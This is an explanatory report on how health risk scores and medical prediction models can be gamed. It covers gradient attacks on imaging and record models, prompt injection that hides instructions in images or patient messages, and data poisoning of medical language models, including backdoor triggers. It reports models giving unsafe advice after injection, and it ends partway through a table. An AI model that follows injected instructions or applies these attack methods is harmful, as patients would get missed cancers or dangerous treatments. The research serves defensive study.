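# Gaming health risk scores: adversarial robustness as a question of patient safety and regulation

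## What is a health risk score, and what counts as gaming one?

A health risk score is a number calculated from a person's recorded data to estimate how likely an outcome is or how much their care will cost, and it is used to help make a decision about them. Hospitals use scores to decide which patient a doctor sees first and which patients on a ward need to be checked again. Transplant systems use them to order waiting lists, and insurers use them to help decide what to cover. Because a score can affect who gets a bed or a payment, people have reasons to raise or lower it, and they can do so honestly or dishonestly.

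### From data to decision

In every such system, someone records data about a patient, a formula turns the data into a score, staff or software compare the score with a threshold (the value at which the decision changes), and an action follows.

The National Early Warning Score, which hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use to spot patients who are getting worse, puts the measurements, the score and the response on one chart. Staff measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each measurement gets up to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a nurse assesses any patient with a total of 1 to 4. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review by a clinician with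 skills in acute illness, and 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a critical-care team, usually with a move to a higher-dependency bed.

Some of those entries leave room for judgement. New confusion alone scores 3 points, and the Royal College of Physicians warns that it may be subtle. The points for receiving oxygen depend on someone's decision to give it. The College also tells clinicians to override a low score whenever they think a patient needs more care.

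The College recommends the same score to ambulance crews and emergency departments for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Organ waiting lists work from laboratory tests. In the United States the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, ranks liver candidates aged 12 and older by their risk of dying soon without a transplant. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD-Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the original formula:

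MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine is a marker of kidney function, bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A candidate whose creatinine rises from 1 to 2 milligrams per decilitre gains 6.6 points. The version in force since July 2023 also counts albumin, a blood protein, and includes an adjustment for women, according to the US Health Resources and Services Administration's notice *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*.

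Other scores affect payments. Under risk adjustment, a payer such as Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65, pays an insurer more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Insurers also use models to approve or refuse claims. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) described insurers that had begun to deny opioid prescriptions based on a risk score for the patient or the prescriber.

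### Published formulas, trained models and language models

NEWS and MELD are short published formulas, so anyone with the chart or a calculator can work out what would raise a score by a point. Machine-learned scores are harder to inspect because software fits their weights to the records of past patients, and the vendor may not publish the result. The Epic Deterioration Index, part of the electronic record system that the American company Epic sells to hospitals, produces a new score every 15 minutes. Epic had not published the index's structure or parameters when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared it with other methods.

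More complex scores are not reliably more accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three public point scores and three proprietary AI scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It measured how well each score ranked patients who died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours above those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A machine-learned score, eCART, did best, at 0.895. But NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.829, about the same as the proprietary Rothman Index (0.828) and higher than the Epic index (0.808).

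False alarms are common even with a good score. In that comparison, only 9.5% of readings with a NEWS of 5 or more were followed within a day by death or transfer to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues point out that false alarms can draw nurses and critical-care beds away from patients who need them more. A false alarm that someone causes deliberately can harm other patients in the same way.

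Some recent scores also use a large language model to process free text. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A conventional model first scores the patient from structured data. If its prediction is uncertain, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of conditions that resemble sepsis. The combined system detected 72.1% of sepsis cases in 2,500 patient encounters, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct; a trial in live use gave similar results. A sentence in a doctor's note can change such a score, whereas NEWS depends only on measurements and boxes on a chart.

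### An invented triage score

Suppose an emergency department uses a score with two inputs, heart rate and the pain a patient reports on a scale from 0 to 10:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −6 + 0.04 × heart rate + 0.3 × reported pain

The sum z can be any number, and the expression on the left converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. An alert fires when this risk reaches 0.40. For a patient with a heart rate of 90 who reports a pain of 4, z = −6 + 3.6 + 1.2 = −1.2, so the risk is 0.23 and the patient waits. If the same patient reports an 8, which no instrument can check, z is 0, the risk is 0.50, and a doctor comes.

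A pain answer of 7 would have been enough to set off the alert (0.43), but 6 would not (0.35). With pain still at 4, the patient's pulse would have to reach 110 on a monitor. Each point of pain counts as much as 7.5 beats a minute in this formula, and a patient can add points just by reporting more pain. The question is still worth keeping because pain helps identify who is ill, and a score without it would miss people in serious trouble whose pulse is normal.

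### Five ways to set off the same alert

Gaming a score means changing its inputs to change the decision, without a matching change in the patient's health. The invented patient, with a heart rate of 90, shows which changes count as gaming and which don't.

| What happened | At the triage desk | Risk | Gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fuller recording | Nobody had asked about pain, and the form held a default of 4. A nurse asks, and the true answer is 8. | 0.50 | No |
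| Selective but true recording | Pain swings between 4 and 8. The nurse enters only the 8, because it sets off the alert. | 0.50 | Yes |
| False recording | Pain is 4. The record shows 8. | 0.50 | Yes |
| Technical attack on the model | Pain is 4 and the record shows 4. Someone has planted doctored cases in the training data, so the weight on pain is 0.6 instead of 0.3. | 0.50 | Yes |
| Ordinary error or drift | Pain is 4. A faulty sensor shows a pulse of 110. | 0.40 | No |

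Every row ends in an alert, and the score alone gives no clue as to which row produced it.

Selective recording causes the most argument, because every entry in it is true. Finlayson and colleagues found an example on the website of the Endocrine Society, an American body of hormone specialists. The site advised doctors not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The patient may well gain the treatment they need. This is still gaming in the sense used here, because the doctor leaves out a true code to change the insurer's decision, but calling it gaming does not imply that the doctor did wrong. Upcoding is easier to judge, because it means recording diagnoses or services as more serious or more numerous than the facts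 support, to raise payment.

Honest, more complete recording is hard to distinguish from selective recording, because a patient's record doesn't show why a diagnosis was added. A clinic that pays staff to look for missed diagnoses may be filling real gaps and raising its income with the same entries. Researchers therefore often measure coding intensity, which is how many more diagnoses are recorded for the same patients under one payment system than under another, whether or not the diagnoses are true.

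### The vocabulary of attacks

Computer scientists came to the problem from security and have their own terms for it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. Evasion alters the input to a trained model. The altered input is called an adversarial example, such as a photograph of a harmless mole with a faint layer of calculated noise that makes a classifier label it malignant. Data poisoning alters the data a model learns from, as with the doctored cases in the table.

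Prompt injection is a way of manipulating language models. An application typically combines its designer's instructions and an outside document into one text, and the model may then follow a line in the document as if it were an instruction. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction to rate the patient as urgent, printed in white type on a white page so that a human reader would miss it.

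A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. For the invented score, the attacker might be a patient in the waiting room who wants to be seen sooner, has heard that pain counts, and controls only their own answer. For data poisoning, the attacker would need to be able to add or edit training records. These attackers require different precautions, so a hospital can't choose the right ones without first identifying which attacker it is concerned about.

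Few of these threats involve breaking into a system. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) note that an attacker can alter an input or poison training data without violating any access right, because they submit data through the same channel as everybody else. Passwords and firewalls do not stop an authorised user from supplying misleading data.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "adversarial". For some years the field concentrated on invisible changes to images. Samuel Finlayson, the lead author of the 2019 article, prefers a wider meaning in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019): any data that someone crafts to influence a model, even if they found it by trial and error. By that definition, a billing office that tries combinations of codes until one is accepted is attacking the insurer's model, and so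 is the patient who says 8. It is still useful to distinguish false records from technical attacks, because an auditor can check a false entry against the patient but would find nothing by looking at the doctored mole photograph.

### Accident and intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues divide the failures of machine learning into intentional ones, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones. Unintentional failures include blurred or tilted images, testing under unrealistic conditions, and distributional shift, where the patients a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) gives an illustrative case of an unintentional failure. An ambulance dispatch centre takes a call about a 20-year-old student with trouble breathing. A triage model rates the case as not life-threatening, the centre sends a basic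 ambulance, and she dies on the way of a blood clot in the lung. Nobody had entered the fact that she had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots.

Most testing of medical models concerns accidental failures like these. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications and found eight different meanings of "robustness". The most common, at 27% of the uses counted, was resistance to mostly unintentional disturbances of the input. Deliberate attacks came up only for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and about 90% of those cases involved models trained on images. Only one study tried such attacks on clinical notes. The review's search ended in March 2023 and excluded papers that only proposed a new attack, so it understates the research on attacks,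 but it is a reasonable guide to what developers check.

A score that withstands accidental errors may not withstand deliberate ones, as the invented score shows. Suppose patients misjudge their pain by up to two points in either direction. A patient whose true pain is 4 then gets a risk between 0.14 and 0.35, which never triggers the alert. In a validation study, the score would appear robust for this patient. But the patient can report any pain level from 0 to 10 and so get a risk as low as 0.08 or as high as 0.65, and a patient who wants the alert will choose a high one.

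Ordinary validation estimates E[L(f(x), y)], the average loss L when the model f scores records x as they happen to arrive and y is the truth. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its data. For evasion, it depends on E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is taken over every version x′ of the record that the attacker could produce. Random variation rarely produces that maximum. The noise on the mole photograph, as Finlayson and colleagues stress, has almost no probability of arising by accident, so no number of ordinary test images would have revealed the weakness.

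How much this matters depends on who supplies the data. Balendran and colleagues hold that adversarial attacks do not occur in real clinical settings, because the people who generate them are mostly those developing or testing models. That may be right for engineered noise, but it overlooks the billing offices that submit data. Finlayson's *FAQ* ranks attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest worry in medical machine learning, well behind both shifts in the data and models that learn the wrong signal. Finlayson suggests that buyers ask whether the person who sends data into a model wants something different from the person who runs it. A radiologist who uses a model to check her own patient's scan has no reason to fool it, but a clinic that sends claims to an insurer's model does. A test on old claims offers little reassurance if the clinics that filed them had not yet learned what the model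 rewards.

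## How have researchers fooled medical prediction models?

Ordinary test data almost never contain the version of a patient's record that would most mislead a model, so researchers search for it. They start with a case that a trained model gets right, limit how much they may change it, and use a computer to find the change that most worsens the model's prediction. They have tried this on scans, intensive-care records, electrocardiograms and clinical text, using research models and simulated conversations rather than systems used in patient care.

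### Gradient attacks

Many of these searches follow the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. For each entry in the input, the gradient gives how fast the loss would grow if that entry rose slightly and the others stayed the same. An attacker uses this to adjust the input until the loss is large, without changing the model's weights. Developers use a similar gradient during training to adjust the weights and reduce the loss.

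The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the original input, f(x) is the model's output, y is the correct answer, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and ε is the most that any entry may change. The attacker uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, adding ε to entries with a plus sign and subtracting ε from those with a minus sign. Even an entry with little effect gets the full change, because the limit applies to each entry separately and the attacker gains nothing by using less of it.

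The invented triage score is z = −6 + 0.04 × heart rate + 0.3 × reported pain. For a patient who does not need urgent care, the loss is −ln(1 − risk), and its gradient for each input is the risk multiplied by that input's weight. Both gradients are positive, so with ε = 1 the method raises the patient's heart rate from 90 to 91 and reported pain from 4 to 5, which increases the risk from 0.23 to 0.30.

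In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can end up in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Each step has length α. The projection, Π, pulls back any entry that has moved more than ε from its original value, so the final input stays within the same limit as before. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker is increasing the loss, because it descends the negative of the loss. Both methods work on any data with a usable gradient. *adverSCarial* notes that researchers have applied both to classifiers that identify cell types from gene activity.

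An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has them and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can send the model many inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute model, find altered inputs that fool it, and submit those to the real model. Using a substitute often works because models trained for the same task tend to fail on the same altered inputs even when their weights differ, a property called transferability that Wiedeman and Wang (2024) describe in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

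### Why small changes to an image add up

Suppose a model estimates the risk of skin cancer from a photograph and, for simplicity, that z is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colours per pixel, has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The weights average 0.01 if we ignore their signs. The model gives one harmless mole a risk of 2%, which corresponds to a z of −3.89.

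The attacker now changes every value by 0.004, about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Nobody could see the difference. Each change adds only 0.00004 to z, but the attacker has chosen every sign so that all the changes push the same way:

Change in z = 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 6.02

That brings z to 2.13 and the risk to about 89%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because some changes raise z, others lower it, and they mostly cancel. It typically shifts z by 0.00004 × √150,528, or about 0.016, enough to move the risk from 2% to 2.03%.

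In a score with three inputs and the same weights, the same attack would raise z by only 0.00012, leaving the risk at 2.0002%. A real score with so few inputs would need heavier weights, but even if each weight were 1, z would rise by only 0.012 and the risk would be 2.02%. To raise z by 6 with those weights, the attacker would have to move each input by 2, twice its full range. Short scores are still easy to game, as the pain question shows, but someone has to enter a value visibly different from the true one.

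### Scans and photographs

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, carried out the experiment that brought these attacks to the attention of medicine. They trained three classifiers to recognise diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and melanoma, a skin cancer. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard image network that they first took ready-trained on everyday photographs. They then ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a maximum change of 0.02 per value. They also tried visible patches, which an attacker designs once and can then place on any image. The accuracies were:

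| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible noise, attacker has the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible noise, made on a substitute model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, attacker has the weights | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, made on a substitute model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

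Random guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of zero means the attacker controlled every answer. Under the white-box noise, the models also gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. The last row is a control that pasted in part of the image the model scored as most typical of the wrong answer. This did far less damage than a designed patch, so the designed patches did more than cover up evidence in the image.

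The black-box rows are a weaker test than the name suggests, because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which an outsider might not know. Finlayson and colleagues respond that medical imaging relied on a handful of standard networks and that developers usually publish which one they used. That was fair at the time, though someone attacking a proprietary product would still have to guess the architecture.

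Later results suggest that newer models have the same weakness. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which a change of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a single-step attack cut the accuracy of a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, from 90.1% to 27.4%.

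Researchers do not fully agree on why this happens. A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but Finlayson and colleagues give the usual explanation that its parts are close to linear, so small changes add up much as they do in the arithmetic for the mole. Wiedeman and Wang prefer the explanation that medical data contain patterns that predict the diagnosis well but mean nothing to a person, and that training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. An attacker can erase or imitate such a pattern without changing anything a doctor would look at. The two accounts are compatible, and the second also explains why an attack on a substitute model works on the target, because both models have learned the same patterns.

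### Health records and heart traces

A health record has far fewer values than an image, and a clinician may read them one by one. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, therefore looked for attacks that change as few entries as possible. Their target was a neural network that predicted death in hospital from 19 vital signs and laboratory tests over 48 hours of intensive care, or 912 entries per patient. It ranked patients well, at 0.909 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attackers had its weights and searched for the altered record x′ that minimised

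max(Z_current(x′) − Z_wanted(x′), 0) + λ × Σ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Z_current and Z_wanted are the network's raw scores for its present prediction and for the one the attacker wants. The first term falls to zero once Z_wanted reaches Z_current. The second penalizes every change, weighted by λ, which leaves most entries unchanged.

The attack changed the prediction to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. It altered about 3% of the entries (27 of 912) and changed none by more than 15% of that measurement's range. Changing a correct prediction of death to one of survival was harder.

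The changes are few but not tiny. If the heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140, 15% of the range would be 15 beats a minute. As a share of the range, that is nearly forty times the change in the mole photograph. Sun and colleagues also didn't require an altered sodium level to agree with the reading an hour earlier, because they wanted to find the measurements where a mistake would matter most, not to imitate a fraudster. Sodium, carbon dioxide and creatinine ranked near the top, and recent readings usually mattered more than old ones.

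Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, attacked simpler models that predict death in hospital from six vital signs, age and sex. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, shifted each input by 5% of the normal spread between patients. On the same ranking scale, the score fell by 0.23 for a logistic regression, the type of formula used in the invented triage score, and by 0.68 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The score did not fall for a third model, which was trained partly on attacked examples.

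Those losses are surprisingly large for eight small changes, but Eniolade measured them on only 100 patients. If about one in nine died, as in the data that Sun and colleagues used, the result depends on roughly 11 deaths. The attack also shifted all the patients' predictions at once, making those who died look safer and those who lived look sicker. Someone gaming a score would normally want to change one record, in one direction.

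The third model's perfect result is uncertain too. Decision trees' outputs jump from one value to another, so they have no useful gradient, and Eniolade instead used the gradient of a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. The model may really have resisted the attack, or the substitute gradient may have pointed in directions that did not affect its output. Eniolade says the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

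A model's apparent robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. On a table of breast-cancer measurements, a single-step attack almost perfectly reversed a logistic regression's ranking of the cases. A second attack, which gradually moved each case towards one with the opposite diagnosis, needed an average of 97 of its 100 permitted steps to change the same model's answer. The measurements were in their original units, so a fixed change could be trivial for one measurement and larger than the whole value of another.

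Some developers use gradient attacks to simulate accidental errors in data. In 2026, *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* applied two such attacks to models that predict lasting symptoms after COVID-19, to mimic noise in laboratory measurements. This is a much harsher test than real noise, because laboratory errors do not all shift the data in the direction that most harms the model's predictions.

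Electrocardiograms fall between images and tables. Each is a long series of voltages, so small changes can add up, but a cardiologist knows what shapes a heart can produce. Ordinary projected gradient descent leaves square steps in the trace that no heart would make. Wiedeman and Wang describe how Han and colleagues had earlier avoided these steps by smoothing the noise as part of the search. The resulting traces looked natural and still fooled the classifier, since the attack had enough values to change that keeping the trace plausible barely weakened it.

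Diagnosis codes can't be changed by small amounts, because a patient's record either contains a code or does not. *SurvAttack* (2024) therefore swaps codes for medically similar ones. It attacks models that predict how long patients will survive, and it needs only their outputs. It scores each possible swap by how much the prediction would change and how close the two codes are in meaning, based on a medical classification of diseases. The attack made the models worse at ranking patients by risk and at predicting survival times.

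### Prompt injection

Prompt injection doesn't require a gradient or the model's weights. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested it on four general-purpose models that read both text and images. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attempts, they inserted an instruction to report that the organ was healthy into either the request or the image.

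GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers in the ordinary images and 89% after a prompt injection. The miss rate rose from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some images the injected text was very small or almost the same colour as its background, so a person would probably overlook it. This hidden text fooled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear lettering did. It worked much less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it reliably.

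None of these models detected cancer well even before the injection, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on one that misses 17% of obvious tumours. The comparison is still informative because the images were the same before and after. The injection worked on every type of image, but about twice as often on tissue slides (61%) as on ultrasound (32%).

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 consultations between a patient and a chatbot and altered one of the patient's messages before it reached the model. Some alterations promoted a treatment in terms that fitted the patient's case, and others supplied invented studies and guidelines. The unsafe advice ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea.

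Three small commercial models gave the advice the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 trials, compared with 4 of 108 when nobody had tampered with the messages. In 75 of the trials, the model was still giving that advice two exchanges later. Claude 3 Haiku refused to suggest thalidomide all three times. The team then tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three leading models as of October 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and it worked in 14 of 15 attempts. This was a small test of a single scenario on models that now have successors, so it gives little information about exact rates, but it does show that the weakness was not limited to small models.

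Neither experiment involved a triage score or an insurer's approval system, and both attacks would harm patients. Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote the message before it reached the model. A clinic trying to influence an insurer's language model would have an easier job, since it writes the letters the model reads and would not need to intercept them.

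### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data used to train a model. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, took The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and replaced a small part of it with medical misinformation that another model had written. When they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with false claims about vaccines, the trained model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to the paper as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The false claims filled 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

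A rise of 4.8% is small compared with the injection results, but it would be hard to notice because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language tests, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The attacker would not need to break into a developer's computers. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, someone could hide false articles in a web page's invisible code and wait for a developer's software to collect them. The team simulated this step and did not plant anything in a commercial model.

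The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. The AI company Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and others, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, even though the largest models' training data contained far more clean text. But this does not show that 250 documents could make a model repeat a false claim about a drug when thousands of accurate documents would contradict it.

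According to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis from January 2026, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in healthcare models, whatever the size of the dataset. The analysis opens with a hypothetical case in which a radiology system misses early lung cancers in certain groups because an insider added 250 images to a set of a million.

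Muhammad and colleagues trained two models to recognise Parkinson's disease from tables of data from 1,084 people, then corrupted the training data or let information about the answer leak into it. The random forest, which had been right 85% of the time, lost 20% of its accuracy, and the decision tree lost more than 10%. Performance gaps between age, sex and race groups also widened. Each altered record carries more weight in a dataset this small than it would in a national one.

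Someone with access to a trained model can insert false medical facts without touching the training data. In 2024 *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described a way to do this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model's performance on other medical tasks stayed the same.

### Access and plausibility

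The attacker's starting point varies widely between experiments. Some experiments produce records that a clinician would believe, while others produce records that could not exist.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Would the altered data look plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, images | The image file, plus the weights or a similar model | Yes for the noise; anyone could see the patches |
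| Sun and colleagues, intensive-care records | The weights and the ability to edit any reading | Uncertain; readings need not agree with each other |
| Eniolade, mortality scores | The inputs and part of the training data | Partly; the changes are small, but they include age and sex |
| Wiedeman and Wang, heart traces | The weights and the recorded signal | Yes, after smoothing |
| *SurvAttack*, diagnosis codes | The codes and the model's outputs | More so than random edits; new codes resemble the old |
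| Clusmann and colleagues, cancer images | The image or request on its way to the model | Yes, if the text is faint or tiny |
| Lee and colleagues, medical advice | Control of the patient's messages | The patient sees nothing odd, but a doctor would question the advice |
| Alber and colleagues, training text | Web pages that a developer will collect | Yes, to software that does not check the facts |

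Attacks that require a model's weights are seriously hindered when the vendor keeps those weights secret. The formulas for scores such as NEWS and MELD are published, so anyone attacking them is in effect a white-box attacker. The small number of inputs still limits these attackers, because a change is hard to hide in a formula with only six or seven inputs.

Fooling a medical prediction model takes less technical skill than it did. Eniolade gave AI agents a model, a dataset and a written description of four tests, and the agents had to write the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 36 of their runs, for about $20 in total, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The agents still needed the model and the patient data, and an outsider would have trouble getting either.

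Eniolade's attack also shows that even small changes to a record can be implausible. It shifts all eight inputs by the same amount, including sex, which a real record can only store as a category. A realistic attack would change only the six vital signs, not age or sex. The result for all eight inputs therefore overstates what someone could do by editing a chart, though by how much is unknown.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) ranks attacks on language models by how likely they are in practice. Typing errors and false information from patients are the most likely, and logic puzzles are the least. Information overload and social engineering (manipulating the user or the model through a false pretext) fall in between. By that ranking, a patient who exaggerates pain to a triage chatbot, which takes no technical knowledge, is a more realistic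 concern than someone who hides text in a scan.

The *SurvAttack* method most resembles what already happens in billing offices. A coder choosing between two similar diagnoses can often defend either one, and may know which pays more under the payer's formula. The software makes the same choice by calculation, across many codes at once. It requires each new code to be medically similar to the original, which keeps the code believable, but it does not check whether the patient has the disease, as an auditor with the full chart still could.

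## When does it pay to alter a score, and who can do it?

Laboratory attacks show what someone could do to a medical model, but not why they would do it, because the researchers had nothing to gain from a false prediction and faced no penalty for causing one. A billing office has to weigh the possible gain against the penalty, and it can often get the decision it wants by choosing a different code.

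### The scorer moves first

Strategic classification is the study of prediction when the people being scored respond to the rule by changing their inputs at a cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each record. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change a record x into another record y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Contestant chooses the y that maximises

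f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant receives 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant therefore alters a rejected record only if it can be changed into an acceptable one at a cost below 2. Jury chooses its rule knowing how Contestant will respond, and aims for decisions that match the truth about the original records.

Their example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in the parents' home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books. The number of books then predicts success much less well, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

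One defence is to raise the threshold. In the invented triage score, a patient with a heart rate of 90 sets off the alert by reporting a pain of 7. Suppose every patient is willing to exaggerate by up to 3 points. If the department raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.62, a patient whose true pain is 7 can still reach it by saying 10, but one whose true pain is 6 can't. The alert again picks out the intended patients, provided they all exaggerate. But a patient who honestly reports an 8 scores 0.50, which is below the new threshold, and waits. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, show that such defences help the institution but leave the people it scores worse off.

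Jury could also keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't expect the secrecy to last, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. They also prove that Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal public rule if the cost is "separable", which roughly means that each record has a value and the cost of changing one record into another is the difference between their values, as with the books. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

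All of this assumes that the scorer knows what a change costs. In US health insurance it usually doesn't. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, point out that penalties for upcoding are so rare that nobody can easily put a price on the risk. They give each insurer its own reluctance to game, λ, and suppose that it reports a diagnosis for whatever share d of its members maximises

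R(d) − λ × c(d − d\*)

where R is the payment, d\* is the share who really have the disease, and c is a cost that grows with the gap between them. In their example, an insurer with a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%. Another has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12%, and reports just under 14%. An auditor who looked only at reported rates would investigate the second insurer, although the first had doubled its figure. Chang and colleagues prove that reported rates can't reveal λ itself, but that an auditor can rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients.

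### Adding the chance of getting caught

A false diagnosis costs almost nothing to type. The expense comes later, if someone discovers it. With detection included, altering a score pays when

p × G > c + q × F

Here p is the chance that the alteration changes the decision, G is the gain if it does, c is the cost of the alteration, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty.

Suppose an unsupported diagnosis is worth $3,000 to whoever adds it, always succeeds, costs $20 in staff time and carries a $12,000 penalty if caught. Adding it pays as long as 3,000 is more than 20 + 12,000q, where q is the chance of getting caught, or until q reaches about 25%. If auditors catch one false entry in 20, each entry still earns $2,380 on average. If they catch one in 100, the penalty would have to be $298,000 to remove the profit. If the payer also takes back the original $3,000, the $12,000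 penalty in effect becomes $15,000, and the break-even chance falls to about 20%.

Many people who could profit from a false entry don't make one, so c and F have to include conscience and reputation as well as money. These deterrents vary with the method. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson expects doctors to balk at sending an insurer a different patient's scan, but thinks many would be comfortable rotating a genuine one or picking the most favourable of several.

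A technical attack also has to earn more than a plain false entry. Suppose auditors catch 10% of false entries, so that each earns $1,780 on average. Software that makes alterations half as likely to be caught saves $600 a claim. If the software costs $60,000, it pays for itself after 100 claims. But if its alterations also fail one time in five, the clinic loses $600 a claim in payments, which cancels the saving.

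Failures on that scale are realistic. Studies of black-box attacks on image classifiers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well against real cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

### Six kinds of attacker

| Who | What they can change | What they stand to gain | Would a technical attack beat a different entry? |
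|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Their own answers and history | Earlier care, a drug, coverage | No; a different answer is free |
| Clinicians | Notes, codes, the choice and angle of images | Approval for a patient, payment, less paperwork | Rarely; perhaps if an insurer's model checks images |
| Hospitals | Coding across thousands of records | Higher payment, fewer refusals | Sometimes; software can search for the best codes |
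| Insurers | The diagnoses they report; their own models and thresholds | Higher payment, fewer claims to pay | Seldom; they can often change the rule itself |
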